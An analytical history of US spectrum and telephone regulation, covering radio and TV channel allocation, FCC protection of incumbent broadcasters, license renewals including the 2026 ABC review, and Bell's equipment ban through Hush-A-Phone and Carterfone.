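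The Federal Radio Commission granted 32 permits for new stations between March 1927 and June 1928, largely in the South, so his claim that it eliminated all new entry is too strong. Over the same period, 47 stations gave up their licenses voluntarily. A newcomer could get a permit if it came from a region with too few stations.

General Order 40, of August 1928, sorted the 90 channels into classes, and in November most stations had to move to a new frequency.

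| Class | Channels | Power limit | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 25,000 watts, or 50,000 on trial | Usually one station in the whole country at night |
| Regional | 44 | 1,000 watts on most, 5,000 on four | Several stations, far apart |
| Local | 6 | 100 watts | Dozens of small stations |

Under the November assignments, 256 stations shared the six local channels. Clear channels had a good technical justification, because only a station with a frequency to itself could reach distant farms at night without heterodynes, the whistles caused by interference between stations. The commission cleared fewer channels than the 50 favored by the engineers it had consulted that April. But engineering could not determine which stations should get the clear channels.

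The commission denied favoring network stations and pointed out that many had joined a network only after receiving a good assignment. It gave the example of WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin. The commission quadrupled the station's power for the summer of 1928 so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his vacation home, and WEBC joined a network soon afterward. The example answers the charge of favoritism, but it also shows how valuable a good assignment was.

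Almost all educational stations received part-time assignments, and their number fell from 98 in 1927 (about 13 percent of all stations) to 43 in 1933 (about 7 percent). The commission was only part of the cause. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, so many had probably given up before the commission existed, and the last years of the decline fell in the Depression. But a college that could broadcast for only a few hours, often when few people listened, had little chance of building the audience or finding the money to continue.

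The Chicago Federation of Labor got on the air with WCFL, but in 1928 it received a secondary place on a clear channel whose main station was in Seattle. Two small Chicago stations whose power had been cut from 500 watts to 100 challenged the Radio Act in court as unconstitutional, but the court upheld it.

### A bargain, or a fear of monopoly?

Hazlett argues that Congress understood that property rights could prevent interference, but rejected them because licensing suited both politicians and the leading broadcasters. Ronald Coase, who argued in 1959 for selling frequencies, had assumed that Congress did not understand this.

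He has good evidence that they understood. In 1925 Hoover distinguished policing interference from choosing who should broadcast. Senator Clarence Dill, the main author of the 1927 act, wrote that the chaos would right itself "as a matter of business" and that the pressing need was for public control. Representative Wallace White, who wrote the rival House bill, said that without a law the courts would eventually give frequencies to whoever had used them first.

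The timing also supports Hazlett. At Hoover's radio conference in November 1925, before interference became a serious problem, broadcasters asked for a stop to new licenses and voted down a proposal to widen the band to 2,000 kilocycles. After the 1926 ruling, Hoover refused to organize a voluntary truce, though nearly all the broadcasters wanted one, and he held no conference that year. Hazlett concludes that Hoover let the chaos grow to get the law he wanted.

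In Hazlett's account, the leading broadcasters kept valuable frequencies without paying for them and gained protection from newcomers, while politicians gained influence over who broadcast and, to some extent, what they broadcast. For instance, the act required stations to treat rival candidates for office equally, which protected sitting politicians from hostile stations. Members of Congress also constantly lobbied the commission over individual licenses. Even advocates for nonprofit stations preferred a commission they could lobby to a market in which they would be outbid, although the commission then treated their stations badly.

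Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Hazlett disproved Coase's account and that broadcasters gained, but they doubt that self-interest was the main motive. In the congressional record they found lawmakers repeatedly worrying that a few owners would control what the country heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start a new one, but nobody could start a new station once all the channels were taken. Senator James Couzens feared that a single company could buy all the stations in Chicago. A market in frequencies would have prevented interference but not this concentration of control. Moss and Fein compare such a market to one in votes, which would be intolerable even though it would give votes to the people who wanted them most.

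The act itself gives their argument some support. It barred foreigners from holding licenses, which was against the interests of incumbents who might want to sell, and it allowed the government to revoke the license of a station that broke the antitrust laws. The leading broadcasters had also backed White's bill, which left licensing mostly with Hoover's department, but Congress created Dill's commission instead. *Oak Leaves* cannot have been the reason Congress wanted a law, because both houses had passed radio bills by July 1926, two months before the other station moved close to WGN's frequency. At most, the case made Congress act sooner and strengthened its opposition to private claims.

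But if lawmakers feared that there were too few channels, the obvious remedy was to open more. The commission refused, saying that the neighboring frequencies were already congested. The industry argued that listeners would have to buy new receivers, but this was a weak argument, since anyone who kept an old one could still have heard the old channels. Fear of monopoly probably explains why Congress would not let anyone own a frequency, while Hazlett better explains why the commission kept the band narrow and favored established stations. Johnson, who expressed the fear of monopoly most eloquently, opposed the House bill because he thought it did too little to prevent one.

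In 1934 Congress re-enacted the 1927 act and gave the commission's work to the new FCC. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, treats the re-enactment as evidence of what Congress had wanted, since Congress had by then seen seven years of results. It is fair evidence that Congress found those results tolerable, but legislators often leave a working agency alone without approving of everything it has done.

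### FM moves to a new band

FM radio carries sound by varying a wave's frequency instead of its strength, which removes most static. It offered new broadcasters a fresh start. In 1940 the FCC authorized commercial FM between 42 and 50 megacycles (a megacycle is 1,000 kilocycles), largely on the terms of FM's developer, Edwin Howard Armstrong, and against RCA's advice. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) reported that all FM stations in an area were to cover the same territory, with no division into clear, regional and local classes.

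Five years later the FCC moved FM to between 88 and 108 megacycles. Time's *Radio* (1945) counted about 500,000 existing sets, which could not receive the new band. The FCC's reason for the move was that the upper atmosphere would at times reflect distant stations' signals in the old band, causing interference. NAB Reports (1945), from the National Association of Broadcasters, printed an estimate that one form of this interference could occur for up to 470 hours per sunspot cycle at 53 megacycles. A cycle lasts about eleven years, so that is roughly half of one percent of the time, although the hours would have been bunched together. Armstrong replied that an FM receiver locks onto the stronger of two signals, so distant stations would do much less harm than the FCC feared.

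Opponents of moving FM to a new band expected the change to delay FM by one to five years, while the FCC answered that a converter costing about $10 would keep an old set usable, as Time reported. Stations could use both bands for a while, but the old one closed in January 1949. Some FM supporters asked for part of the old band back, and the FCC refused, partly because tests of the two bands had been inconclusive.

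Critics charged that the move was meant to protect AM radio, according to We Are Broadcasters (2020), a broadcasters' website. Companies' positions do not fit this charge very well. CBS, which had a large AM network, supported the move. But RCA and its network NBC, which had at least as much to lose from FM, opposed it, as did General Electric and the FM broadcasters' own association. The historian Hugh Slotten also criticizes an earlier account of the move for relying on a biography of Armstrong for its analysis and using no archives. The new band was two and a half times as wide as the old one, which left room for more stations in the long run.

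The FCC may well have acted in good faith, but its decision hurt the newcomers and their listeners, since AM stations kept their frequencies and every AM set still worked.

### Television channels after the freeze

In 1948 the FCC stopped granting permits for new television stations because existing ones were interfering with one another and the agency needed a better national plan. Stations already on the air kept broadcasting and faced hardly any new competitors for almost four years.

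The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* ended the freeze in April 1952 with a table assigning channels to specific cities. The table covered 12 very high frequency (VHF) channels, numbered 2 to 13, and 70 ultra high frequency (UHF) channels. According to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*, the plan also moved dozens of existing VHF stations to reduce interference and reserved channels for education in hundreds of communities. College broadcasters had received no such reservations in 1928.

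Twelve VHF channels could support only a limited number of stations. Stations on the same channel had to be far apart, and stations in the same city could not use neighboring channels without interfering with each other, so nearby cities had to divide the twelve among them. The FCC also wanted as many communities as possible to have their own station, and a larger city could not use a channel that the FCC had given to a smaller city nearby.

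The FCC's plan gave Detroit, the country's fifth-largest metropolitan area, three VHF channels and three UHF, and gave Springfield, Illinois, one VHF and two UHF. According to the text of the plan printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1952), the FCC refused Detroit a fourth VHF channel, which would have meant taking one from Toledo and moving another from Flint to Bay City and Saginaw. In a later case about Hartford, Judge Prettyman put the total for Connecticut and Rhode Island at four VHF stations and thirteen UHF.

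The UHF channels gave newcomers less room than their number suggested, because most sets in use could not receive UHF without a converter and UHF signals did not reach as far as VHF. In cities with both kinds of station, viewers could watch VHF without buying anything, so advertisers and networks preferred VHF stations, which gave viewers even less reason to buy a converter. In most cities, the number of strong network outlets was therefore the number of VHF channels, usually two or three.

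Some people in the industry expected this. CBS had opposed mixing VHF and UHF channels in the same city since 1949, and many manufacturers wanted as little overlap as possible. If each city had received only one type, its stations could have competed on equal terms. The FCC mixed them anyway, apparently because it believed UHF would catch up. Television Digest's *Dangers Seen in UHF Channel Spacing* (1952) reported that a Westinghouse engineer had found worse interference between UHF stations than the FCC had assumed. An engineering critique printed with the plan in Broadcasting Telecasting objected instead that the FCC required too much distance between stations, which wasted channels.

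VHF stations still earned far higher rents than UHF stations in 1975, according to estimates that Hazlett reproduces. The rents of 492 VHF stations came to about $847 million a year in 1985 dollars, or $1.7 million per station. The rents of 177 UHF stations came to $11 million, or about $63,000 per station.

The DuMont network, owned by a maker of television sets, had asked the FCC for four VHF channels in each of the largest markets. It warned that with only one or two, it would find no affiliates there except UHF stations, which would take years to develop. NBC, CBS and ABC would have first claim on the VHF stations because they were stronger or had existing ties through radio. Without a fourth VHF channel, DuMont had to rely on stations that most people's sets could not receive, and it stopped operating as a network in the mid-1950s. *Bert might enjoy reading about the 1952 FCC spectrum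 allocation decision*, a mailing-list post, blames DuMont's end on the FCC's plan to spread channels widely. It quotes a passage from Hazlett's book *The Political Spectrum* that describes the larger networks, CBS above all, as favoring the plan. But DuMont also had no radio network to supply it with money, performers and loyal affiliates, so a fourth VHF channel in the big cities might not have saved it.

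## Licensed broadcasters are shielded from new rivals, 1940 to 1996

The FCC's channel assignments limited how many stations a city could have. Where a frequency was still free, an existing station that wanted to keep a rival out usually argued that the town could not support both.

The leading decision on this argument is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). In January 1936 the Telegraph Herald, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to build a radio station there. Sanders Brothers owned WKBB, across the Mississippi in East Dubuque, Illinois, and had applied to move it to Dubuque. It told the FCC that Dubuque had too little advertising and too little talent for two stations. WKBB was already losing money, and more than half of the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had bought time on the station. An FCC examiner recommended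 turning the newspaper down, but the commission approved both applications. An appeals court then set aside the newspaper's permit because the commission had made no finding about the harm to WKBB.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that financial harm to an existing station is not in itself a reason to refuse a new one. Congress had treated telephone companies much like railroads but left broadcasters to "survive or succumb" according to how well their programs pleased the public. If an incumbent's losses were reason enough to refuse a rival a license, the FCC would be granting monopolies without the power it should then have over rates and programs. The Court added that a license gave its holder no property right, lasted three years at most, and might not be renewed.

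But the Court also said that competition could matter if it would ruin both stations or leave both giving poor service. And although an incumbent's own losses were no ground for refusing a rival's license, the Court let the incumbent appeal against it. Perhaps nobody else would have enough reason to point out the FCC's legal errors. An incumbent with a weak case could therefore keep a newcomer in court. The Telegraph Herald waited more than four years from its application to the final ruling.

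### The Carroll test

For most of the next two decades the FCC disregarded the exception for ruinous competition. In 1958 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to the agency, forced it to stop in *Carroll Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*. Carroll had a radio station in Carrollton, Georgia, a town of 8,600, and objected to a new station twelve miles away in Bremen, a town of 2,300. The FCC replied that it had no power to consider the effects of lawful competition.

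Judge Prettyman agreed that the public has no interest in whether a station makes $5,000 or $50,000. But he reasoned that if a town's advertising could pay for only one good station, licensing two might leave the town without a good one. So when an incumbent offered to prove that a new station would harm the public, the FCC had to hear the evidence and, if it was substantial, make a finding. Prettyman called proving this harm "a heavy burden".

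The FCC protested that it lacked the tools for this kind of economic calculation, and Prettyman answered that it didn't need elaborate ones. The FCC probably did lack them. *Changes in Selected Broadcast and Cable Television Reporting Requirements* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, describes a 1976 study in which FCC staff tried to predict television stations' profits from the stations' own financial reports. None of their methods worked well, and they worked worst for UHF stations and stations without a network, the stations most likely to fail.

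The D.C. Circuit's *WLVA, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972) recounts how the FCC handled incumbents' objections to new rivals. At first the FCC held a hearing for almost any incumbent that alleged harm to the public, which took up much of its time. In 1960 Congress required objectors to state specific facts. In 1964 the FCC began requiring them to analyze all the advertising revenue in the area, describe competing media, and give the cost of their public service programs. It then refused every request for a hearing except the one in the case that had produced these requirements. The court reversed some of the refusals because an incumbent could hardly know in advance which advertisers it would lose, but warned that incumbents would be tempted to use hearings to delay competition.

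The WLVA case shows that even a weak rival could draw an objection. WLVA, the ABC station in Lynchburg, Virginia, had a signal that covered 326,000 homes. WRFT, a UHF station in Roanoke that also carried ABC, reached about 1,000 homes in prime time in late 1967. In June 1969 WRFT asked the FCC to let it raise its power and move its antenna to a mountain that two larger stations already used. WLVA argued that the FCC should refuse unless it also approved WLVA's move to a better site. The FCC approved WRFT's application without a hearing in September 1970, and the court upheld the decision in 1972. WRFT's debts had meanwhile passed $450,000 and were growing by $10,000 a month.

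Quello wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James B. Quello* (1987) that the FCC had apparently never refused an application because of the Carroll doctrine, and that the doctrine only delayed service to the public. Delay still helped incumbents, however, and some newcomers may have given up or never applied, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

The FCC abolished the doctrine in November 1987. According to GAO, the FCC had reviewed past claims and found none with enough evidence of a net loss of service. It also rejected the idea of ruinous competition and preferred to rely on the market. Quello supported abolishing the doctrine but not this broader reasoning. He cited FCC research showing that a new radio station drew 50 to 70 percent of its revenue from new advertising, with the rest coming from existing stations. This is a fair objection to the claim that new stations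 never hurt old ones, but thirty years of the doctrine had not produced a single case in which the harm justified keeping a new station out.

Two related policies had more effect. One, dating from 1960, protected UHF stations, and the FCC used it to refuse a VHF station's proposal because it might injure a UHF station. In 1969 an examiner recommended refusing WLVA's move for a similar reason, the harm to WRFT. The policy helped the weaker and usually newer station, so protection from competition did not always favor established firms. The other policy, from 1965, required applicants to show that they could run a new station for a year without revenue. The FCC cut the period to three months between 1978 and 1981, partly to help minority applicants, after finding little evidence that the longer period had prevented radio stations from failing.

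### Cable television

Broadcasters had much more success arguing economic harm against cable than they ever had against another station. Cable systems began in the late 1940s as shared antennas for towns with poor reception, and broadcasters had little reason to object until operators started using microwave relays to bring in stations from distant cities. In 1962 the FCC refused to let a relay company carry additional distant stations to cable systems in Wyoming because the local station might not survive, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal.

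The FCC worried that if cable took enough viewers to close the local station, people who lived beyond the cable lines or could not afford the monthly fee would lose free television and get nothing in return. This was a reasonable concern in a small Wyoming town, but in 1966 the FCC applied it to the country's hundred largest television markets. A cable system there could not bring in a distant station unless it proved at a hearing that this would serve the public interest, including the growth of UHF. This reversed the burden of proof under Carroll, which had required an incumbent to prove that a newcomer would do harm.

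In 1972 the FCC replaced the hearings with quotas. In the fifty largest markets, a cable system could import enough distant stations to offer three network stations and three independents, including local ones. It could always import at least two. Other rules limited pay channels, which the FCC feared would outbid free television for the best programs, a practice it called siphoning. By 1975 pay channels could not show most films between three and ten years old, or sports events that free television had carried in the previous five years. Films and sports together could fill no more than 90 percent of a pay channel's schedule, and the channel could not carry advertising.

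The D.C. Circuit struck down the pay-cable rules in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977). It found that the FCC had little more than speculation to show that siphoning would occur or hurt viewers, and that the rules restricted speech more than the Constitution allowed. The court also criticized the private lobbying of commissioners while they were writing the rules. In 1980 the FCC repealed the limits on distant stations, after finding in its own economic study that distant stations would take only a small part of local stations' audiences.

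About 10 million households had cable in 1975, about 17 million in 1980 and more than 50 million in 1990. Repeal contributed to this growth, but so did satellites. From 1975 a channel could use a satellite to reach cable systems across the country, which made cable worth buying even where reception was good.

Broadcasters were right that they would lose viewers. The three big networks' share of the prime-time audience fell from about 90 percent in the late 1970s to less than 70 percent by 1990. But free local television survived, and the number of commercial stations grew from 728 in early 1979 to about 1,100 by 1990. The UHF stations that the rules were supposed to protect did well, partly because cable gave them as clear a picture as their VHF competitors had. By 1987, according to GAO, the FCC thought the gap between the two had largely closed, though Quello pointed out that most UHF stations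 still sold for less than comparable VHF stations.

Another fear was that cable systems would drop local stations if no rule required them to carry any. Courts struck down the carriage rules in 1985 and 1987. A few years later, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cable systems still carried most of the stations the rules had required them to carry. They had a commercial reason to keep local stations because subscribers wanted them.

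By then cable operators had become incumbents themselves. In 1977 a Florida county applied to rebroadcast five Miami stations over the air. The local cable company asked the FCC to refuse, arguing that the competition would harm the company and, in turn, the public.

### Renewal

A newcomer that could not find a free channel could apply for an incumbent's channel when the incumbent's license came up for renewal. The FCC then had to compare the two applicants in a single hearing. Its 1965 criteria, written for new stations, favored applicants who owned no other stations or newspapers and would run the station themselves. A successful broadcaster was likely to do badly on both criteria.

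In January 1969 the FCC took Boston's Channel 5 away from WHDH, which belonged to the Herald-Traveler newspaper, and awarded it to a local group with few other media interests. WHDH was an unusual incumbent in that it held only a four-month license, because the newspaper's head had met privately with the FCC's chairman during the original contest for the channel. But other broadcasters feared they would be next. The new owners went on the air in March 1972, and the newspaper, which had depended on the station's profits, shut down a few months later.

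The FCC moved quickly to reassure the industry. In 1970, according to GAO's *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), it announced that it would renew any license whose holder had substantially served local needs, without considering the challenger. The D.C. Circuit struck this policy down in 1971 because the Communications Act entitled every applicant to a full hearing. The court accepted that incumbents needed some assurance of renewal, but it reserved any large advantage for those whose service had been "superior".

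The FCC kept holding hearings but gave the incumbent's record so much weight that the incumbent won. In a 1976 case, the challenger was ahead on ownership and other criteria, but the FCC renewed the incumbent's license because the station's service was well above mediocre. The D.C. Circuit overturned the decision in 1978 and softened its ruling four months later. In 1982 the court accepted the FCC's revised reasoning for the same result, and the preference for incumbents became known as the renewal expectancy.

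The criteria were vague enough to support almost any outcome. In June 1978 four commissioners voted to renew a license because they found the station's programs substantial and deserving of major credit. The other three rated the same programs between mediocre and average and thought they should count heavily against the station.

GAO found that the FCC revoked 31 commercial licenses and refused to renew 77 between 1934 and 1979, and that only one incumbent lost its license to a challenger in a comparative hearing. In fiscal years 1975 to 1977, the FCC refused 23 renewals while processing about 3,000 applications a year, or roughly one refusal in 400. Most of the stations it punished paid a fine. Fewer than 1 percent of the 527 station managers GAO surveyed had ever faced a competing application, and at least 60 percent said the possibility of one had little or no influence on their programs.

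Supporters of the preference argued that nobody would build a good station, or lend money for one, if a rival could take the license after three years. GAO's survey gives this only modest support. About 21 percent of managers said the three-year term had seriously hurt their planning or development of facilities, about 17 percent said it had seriously hurt financing, and 8 percent said so of staffing. But these managers already expected renewal, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would have behaved if challengers had often won.

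A better argument was that the FCC had no sound way to choose. It had to compare the incumbent's record with the challenger's promises, and the contest encouraged both to promise more public service programs than they were likely to deliver. One hearing lasted five years and cost the two sides $3.5 million, and another took more than nine years. Some challengers seem to have wanted a payment for withdrawing more than they wanted the station, and Broadcasting (1987) reported that the FCC had acted to limit payments arising from such challenges.

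Critics argued that the preference turned a three-year license into something close to property. Buyers were confident of renewal, so they still paid far more for stations than the equipment was worth, as RCA had for WEAF in 1926. The preference also removed most of the pressure that competing applications were meant to put on bad stations. Both sides had a point, because hearings were a poor way to choose a broadcaster, but the usual alternative was to keep the incumbent. Auctions, which came later, would have avoided both problems when a license was first granted.

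Congress ended competing applications in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under the act, the FCC must renew a station's license if the station has served the public interest and its owner has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The FCC can consider other applicants only after it has denied the incumbent's renewal. The act also lengthened license terms to up to eight years. In a 1998 order, the FCC kept the renewal expectancy as "the most important factor" in challenges already under way.

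### Pressure on license holders

Even a broadcaster that was almost certain of renewal had good reason to avoid a hearing. Press reports in 1975 put the cost of defending a license in one at between $100,000 and $1.5 million. After a 1966 court ruling gave listeners the right to contest renewals, citizens' groups used that right to bargain with broadcasters. In a 1977 agreement, one broadcaster promised to end its joint ownership of a newspaper and a television station within four years and to set up a scholarship fund for women in broadcasting. The group that had opposed its renewal then urged the FCC to grant it, and the FCC canceled the hearing. GAO noted that the FCC itself could not have imposed terms such as the scholarship fund. Only about 8 percent of television managers in the survey, however, had made such a bargain.

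Government officials can exert the same kind of pressure. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programs, and in Sanders Brothers the Supreme Court said the agency had no supervisory control over them. But the FCC has to judge whether a station serves the public interest, and when a broadcaster is sold, its licenses cannot be transferred without the agency's approval.

In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owned CBS, to Skydance, after Skydance promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. That September, FCC chairman Brendan Carr urged Disney, which owns ABC, and the owners of local ABC stations to act against the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over his remarks about the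 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and warned that the FCC would otherwise have more work to do. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a merger, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for nearly a week.

In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC to file early to renew the licenses of its eight stations (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*), though the licenses were not close to expiring. The order came during a dispute over a Kimmel joke that had offended Trump, but the FCC cited the diversity practices of ABC's owner, Disney (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). The FCC was also pressing ABC to give rival candidates equal time on its talk show "The View", which the agency had exempted as a news program in 2002.

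ABC called the review retaliation for its programs and a warning to every media company. Patton (2026), in *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review*, reported that more than 140,000 comments from the stations' communities had supported the stations. ABC had urged its viewers to write in, so the count is better evidence of its reach than of the merits of the review. Carr defended the review by arguing that broadcasters had agreed to serve the public interest in exchange for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars.

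Carr is right that the airwaves are a valuable gift, and decades of protection for broadcasters made it more valuable. But his argument does not explain why the FCC singled out ABC's stations or why it could not wait until their licenses were due for renewal. The timing and Trump's repeated calls for Kimmel to be fired give ABC's account some support but do not prove the commissioners' motives.

ABC sued under the First Amendment. In August the FCC accused the network of a disinformation campaign and said its own actions were in the public interest (Manfredi 2026, *FCC Slams ABC for 'Ongoing Disinformation Campaign'*). Carr said on October 1 that the FCC had made no decision about the eight licenses and that Disney had sued too early and in the wrong court (Hearn 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). Disney and ABC answered in a court filing that the FCC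 was using the reviews to pressure the network while avoiding the courts, and had passed over less intrusive options (Katz 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*).

If Carr is right about the timing, ABC cannot get a court ruling on the review until the FCC finishes it, and the FCC decides when to finish. Newspapers and cable channels have no station licenses for the FCC to review.

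## Bell's equipment ban is replaced by a technical standard, 1948 to 2001

Broadcasters had to persuade the FCC to refuse a rival a license, but Bell, by then a regulated monopoly in most of the country, could keep out rival equipment makers with a rule it had written itself. Telephone companies filed tariffs with the FCC that set out their prices and conditions and bound every customer. Bell's tariff forbade customers to attach any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the telephone company", and Bell could cut off a customer's service if it found such a device on the line. Similar clauses had appeared in Bell's contracts with subscribers as early as 1899 and in its state tariffs from 1913 (Tran, *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, 2019).

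Customers rented their telephones from Bell, and Bell bought nearly all of them from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. The ban therefore gave Bell a second monopoly, in equipment. Bell's main defense of the ban was that a bad device on one line could harm the whole network. *The Unraveling, Part 1*, a post on a blog about the history of technology, gives two other arguments for it: Bell owned the telephones, and its income from renting extras such as signal lights and shoulder rests helped keep basic service cheap. The argument about cheap service had nothing to do with safety, but it came up again whenever the safety argument looked weak.

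### A cup on a telephone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. A tiny Manhattan company had sold it since 1921. Most of the roughly 125,000 sold by 1949 fitted an obsolete type of telephone. Tran estimates that about 40,000 were still in use in early 1950, when Bell had more than 35 million telephones in service. Bell warned users and shops that its tariff prohibited the cup, and some distributors stopped selling it.

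The company and its president, Harry Tuttle, complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in January 1950, issued an initial decision for Bell in February 1951 and heard arguments that November. It took four more years to reach a final decision, again for Bell. The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage. Bell had alleged only one physical effect, that the clumsy cup would leave more telephones off the hook, and the FCC dismissed this as "largely conjectural". It ruled against the cup because it degraded the sound of calls. When a speaker pressed the cup to his face for full privacy, his voice dropped by up to 13 decibels and reached the other person somewhat distorted. The FCC called this a public detriment and decided it outweighed the user's privacy.

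The D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). Judge David Bazelon noted that anyone could muffle a call by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. Bell did not object to this, though a hand might distort the voice more than the device did. Either method affected only the two people on the call. The tariff therefore interfered with a subscriber's right to use his telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this test, Bell could not ban a device merely because it was useless, ugly or bad for its owner's calls.

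In a footnote, the court also criticized the procedure as "inherently unfair" but did not rule on it. Bell could sell its own accessories until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission to start, and in this case the wait had lasted seven years.

In February 1957 the FCC ordered Bell to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure its employees, its facilities or the public's use of the telephone. Bell changed its tariff as little as it could. According to a history that Tran quotes, Bell kept its ban on all electrically connected devices and left the makers of other devices to prove them harmless. The FCC let the new tariff take effect. Over the next decade, when people asked about attachments, it cited the remaining prohibitions without questioning whether they were lawful.

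### Carterfone and the burden of proof

Thomas Carter, a Dallas businessman, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a mobile radio, for instance in an oil field. An operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. The device was not wired to Bell's line. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, but Bell told its customers that using one broke the tariff. He sued under the antitrust laws, and in 1966 the courts asked the FCC to decide whether the tariff was valid.

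According to Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, Bell argued that the Carterfone's maker was an unstable firm, that the device was not useful, and that customers would blame the telephone company when it failed. The FCC had readily accepted such arguments in the 1940s and 1950s. But Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau from 1963, was studying how computers could use the telephone network, and he wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it would inconvenience its buyers.

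The FCC's hearing examiner found in 1967 that the Carterfone was harmless and that Bell could not keep banning it. But he would have kept the general ban because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners went further in the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). They agreed that the device was harmless, said nobody had shown that the risk the examiner feared was substantial, and struck down the ban for all connecting devices.

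AT&T had argued that it could not be responsible for the system unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC found no adequate evidence for the first point. On the second, it said that Bell could improve the network and revise its standards whenever it liked, and that anyone with an outdated device would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The tariff was wrong because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could not excuse itself by saying that it had not known the Carterfone was harmless, since it had banned the device without regard to its effects.

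The decision shifted the burden of proof from manufacturers to Bell, which now had to show harm. The Supreme Court of California later read the decision as requiring actual or probable harm to the network, not merely possible harm. But the FCC invited the telephone companies to propose new tariffs with "reasonable standards" instead of writing its own replacement for the ban. This gave Bell the first chance to decide how its competitors would connect.

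### The protective connecting device

AT&T's new chairman, H. I. Romnes, had said in 1967 that suitable "buffer devices" could protect the network, and a committee of AT&T engineers worked out the details. From January 1969, customers could connect their own answering machines, modems and switchboards, but electrical connections generally had to go through a protective connecting arrangement, a device Bell supplied to screen out harmful signals. Customers paid Bell an installation charge and a monthly rent for it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*. Bell also reserved dialing and other control signals for its own equipment, with a few exceptions, so a household still could not buy an ordinary telephone and plug it in.

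The new tariff also set numerical limits on the signals a customer's equipment could send. One limit forbade signals whose energy lay only between 2,450 and 2,750 hertz, presumably because Bell's engineers had warned that a 2,600-hertz tone could disconnect a call. So at least some of the hazards were real. But a manufacturer could design its equipment to stay within the limit, and it is hard to see why the customer then needed a device from Bell as well.

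Many parties objected to the tariff, including the Defense Department, the Small Business Administration and Carter, and the Justice Department asked for an investigation. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the tariff take effect anyway but said it was not approving it. In its view, the Carterfone decision gave customers a right to add equipment to the telephone system but not to replace parts of it, such as the telephone. It planned to settle the remaining questions in informal technical conferences. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, predicting that large companies would be well represented at these conferences and that people who wanted to buy their own telephone would not. He wrote that avoiding a formal hearing could only cause delay. He was right about the delay, since another eight years passed before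 a court upheld the rules that replaced the device.

Temin notes that much outside equipment had already been connected without protection. Military bases used their own under special letters, television networks sent signals directly over Bell's lines, and small independent telephone companies, some of them quite primitive, had long been linked to the network. All this had apparently caused no trouble, but most of these organizations had their own engineers, so their experience is weaker evidence of what would happen when millions of households plugged in cheap answering machines.

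Much of the anger was about the charge for the device. AT&T's committee reasoned that if the device were free, ordinary customers would pay for the experiments of computer users. Temin finds this too narrow, because if the device protected everyone's network, everyone could reasonably have paid for it, and if it only calmed Bell's fears, Bell should have paid. The FCC did not concern itself with the price. Bell said the charges only covered its costs, but they still made a competitor's product more expensive to use.

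The plaintiff in *Essential Communications Systems Inc v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* was a distributor that bought the Code-a-Phone answering machine from the same manufacturer as New Jersey Bell. It alleged that its own customers had to lease an unnecessary connecting device from Bell, and that Bell had introduced the requirement to hinder competition. In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a jury had found that AT&T illegally monopolized the equipment market, mainly by requiring the device and by opposing certification standards that would have made the device unnecessary.

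Temin takes a kinder view of AT&T's motives. He regards the device as the company's first real step toward competition and finds it ironic that antitrust lawyers attacked it. Strassburg, too, later testified that AT&T had gone "well beyond the requirements of Carterfone". Customers could connect far more equipment in 1969 than in 1967. But AT&T had designed an arrangement in which its competitors' customers paid it rent, and AT&T defended that arrangement long after others had proposed a cheaper alternative.

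### The 1970 study

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether it was technically necessary for Bell to supply the signaling equipment and connecting devices, and what standards might take their place. The Academy answered in June 1970 with *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area*.

The study's first finding, which favored Bell, was that uncontrolled connection to the network as it then existed would be harmful. The panel investigated hazardous voltages, excessively strong signals, electrically unbalanced lines and faulty control signals, any of which could affect telephone workers, equipment or other people's calls. It also found that the signal limits in Bell's tariff had a sound technical basis.

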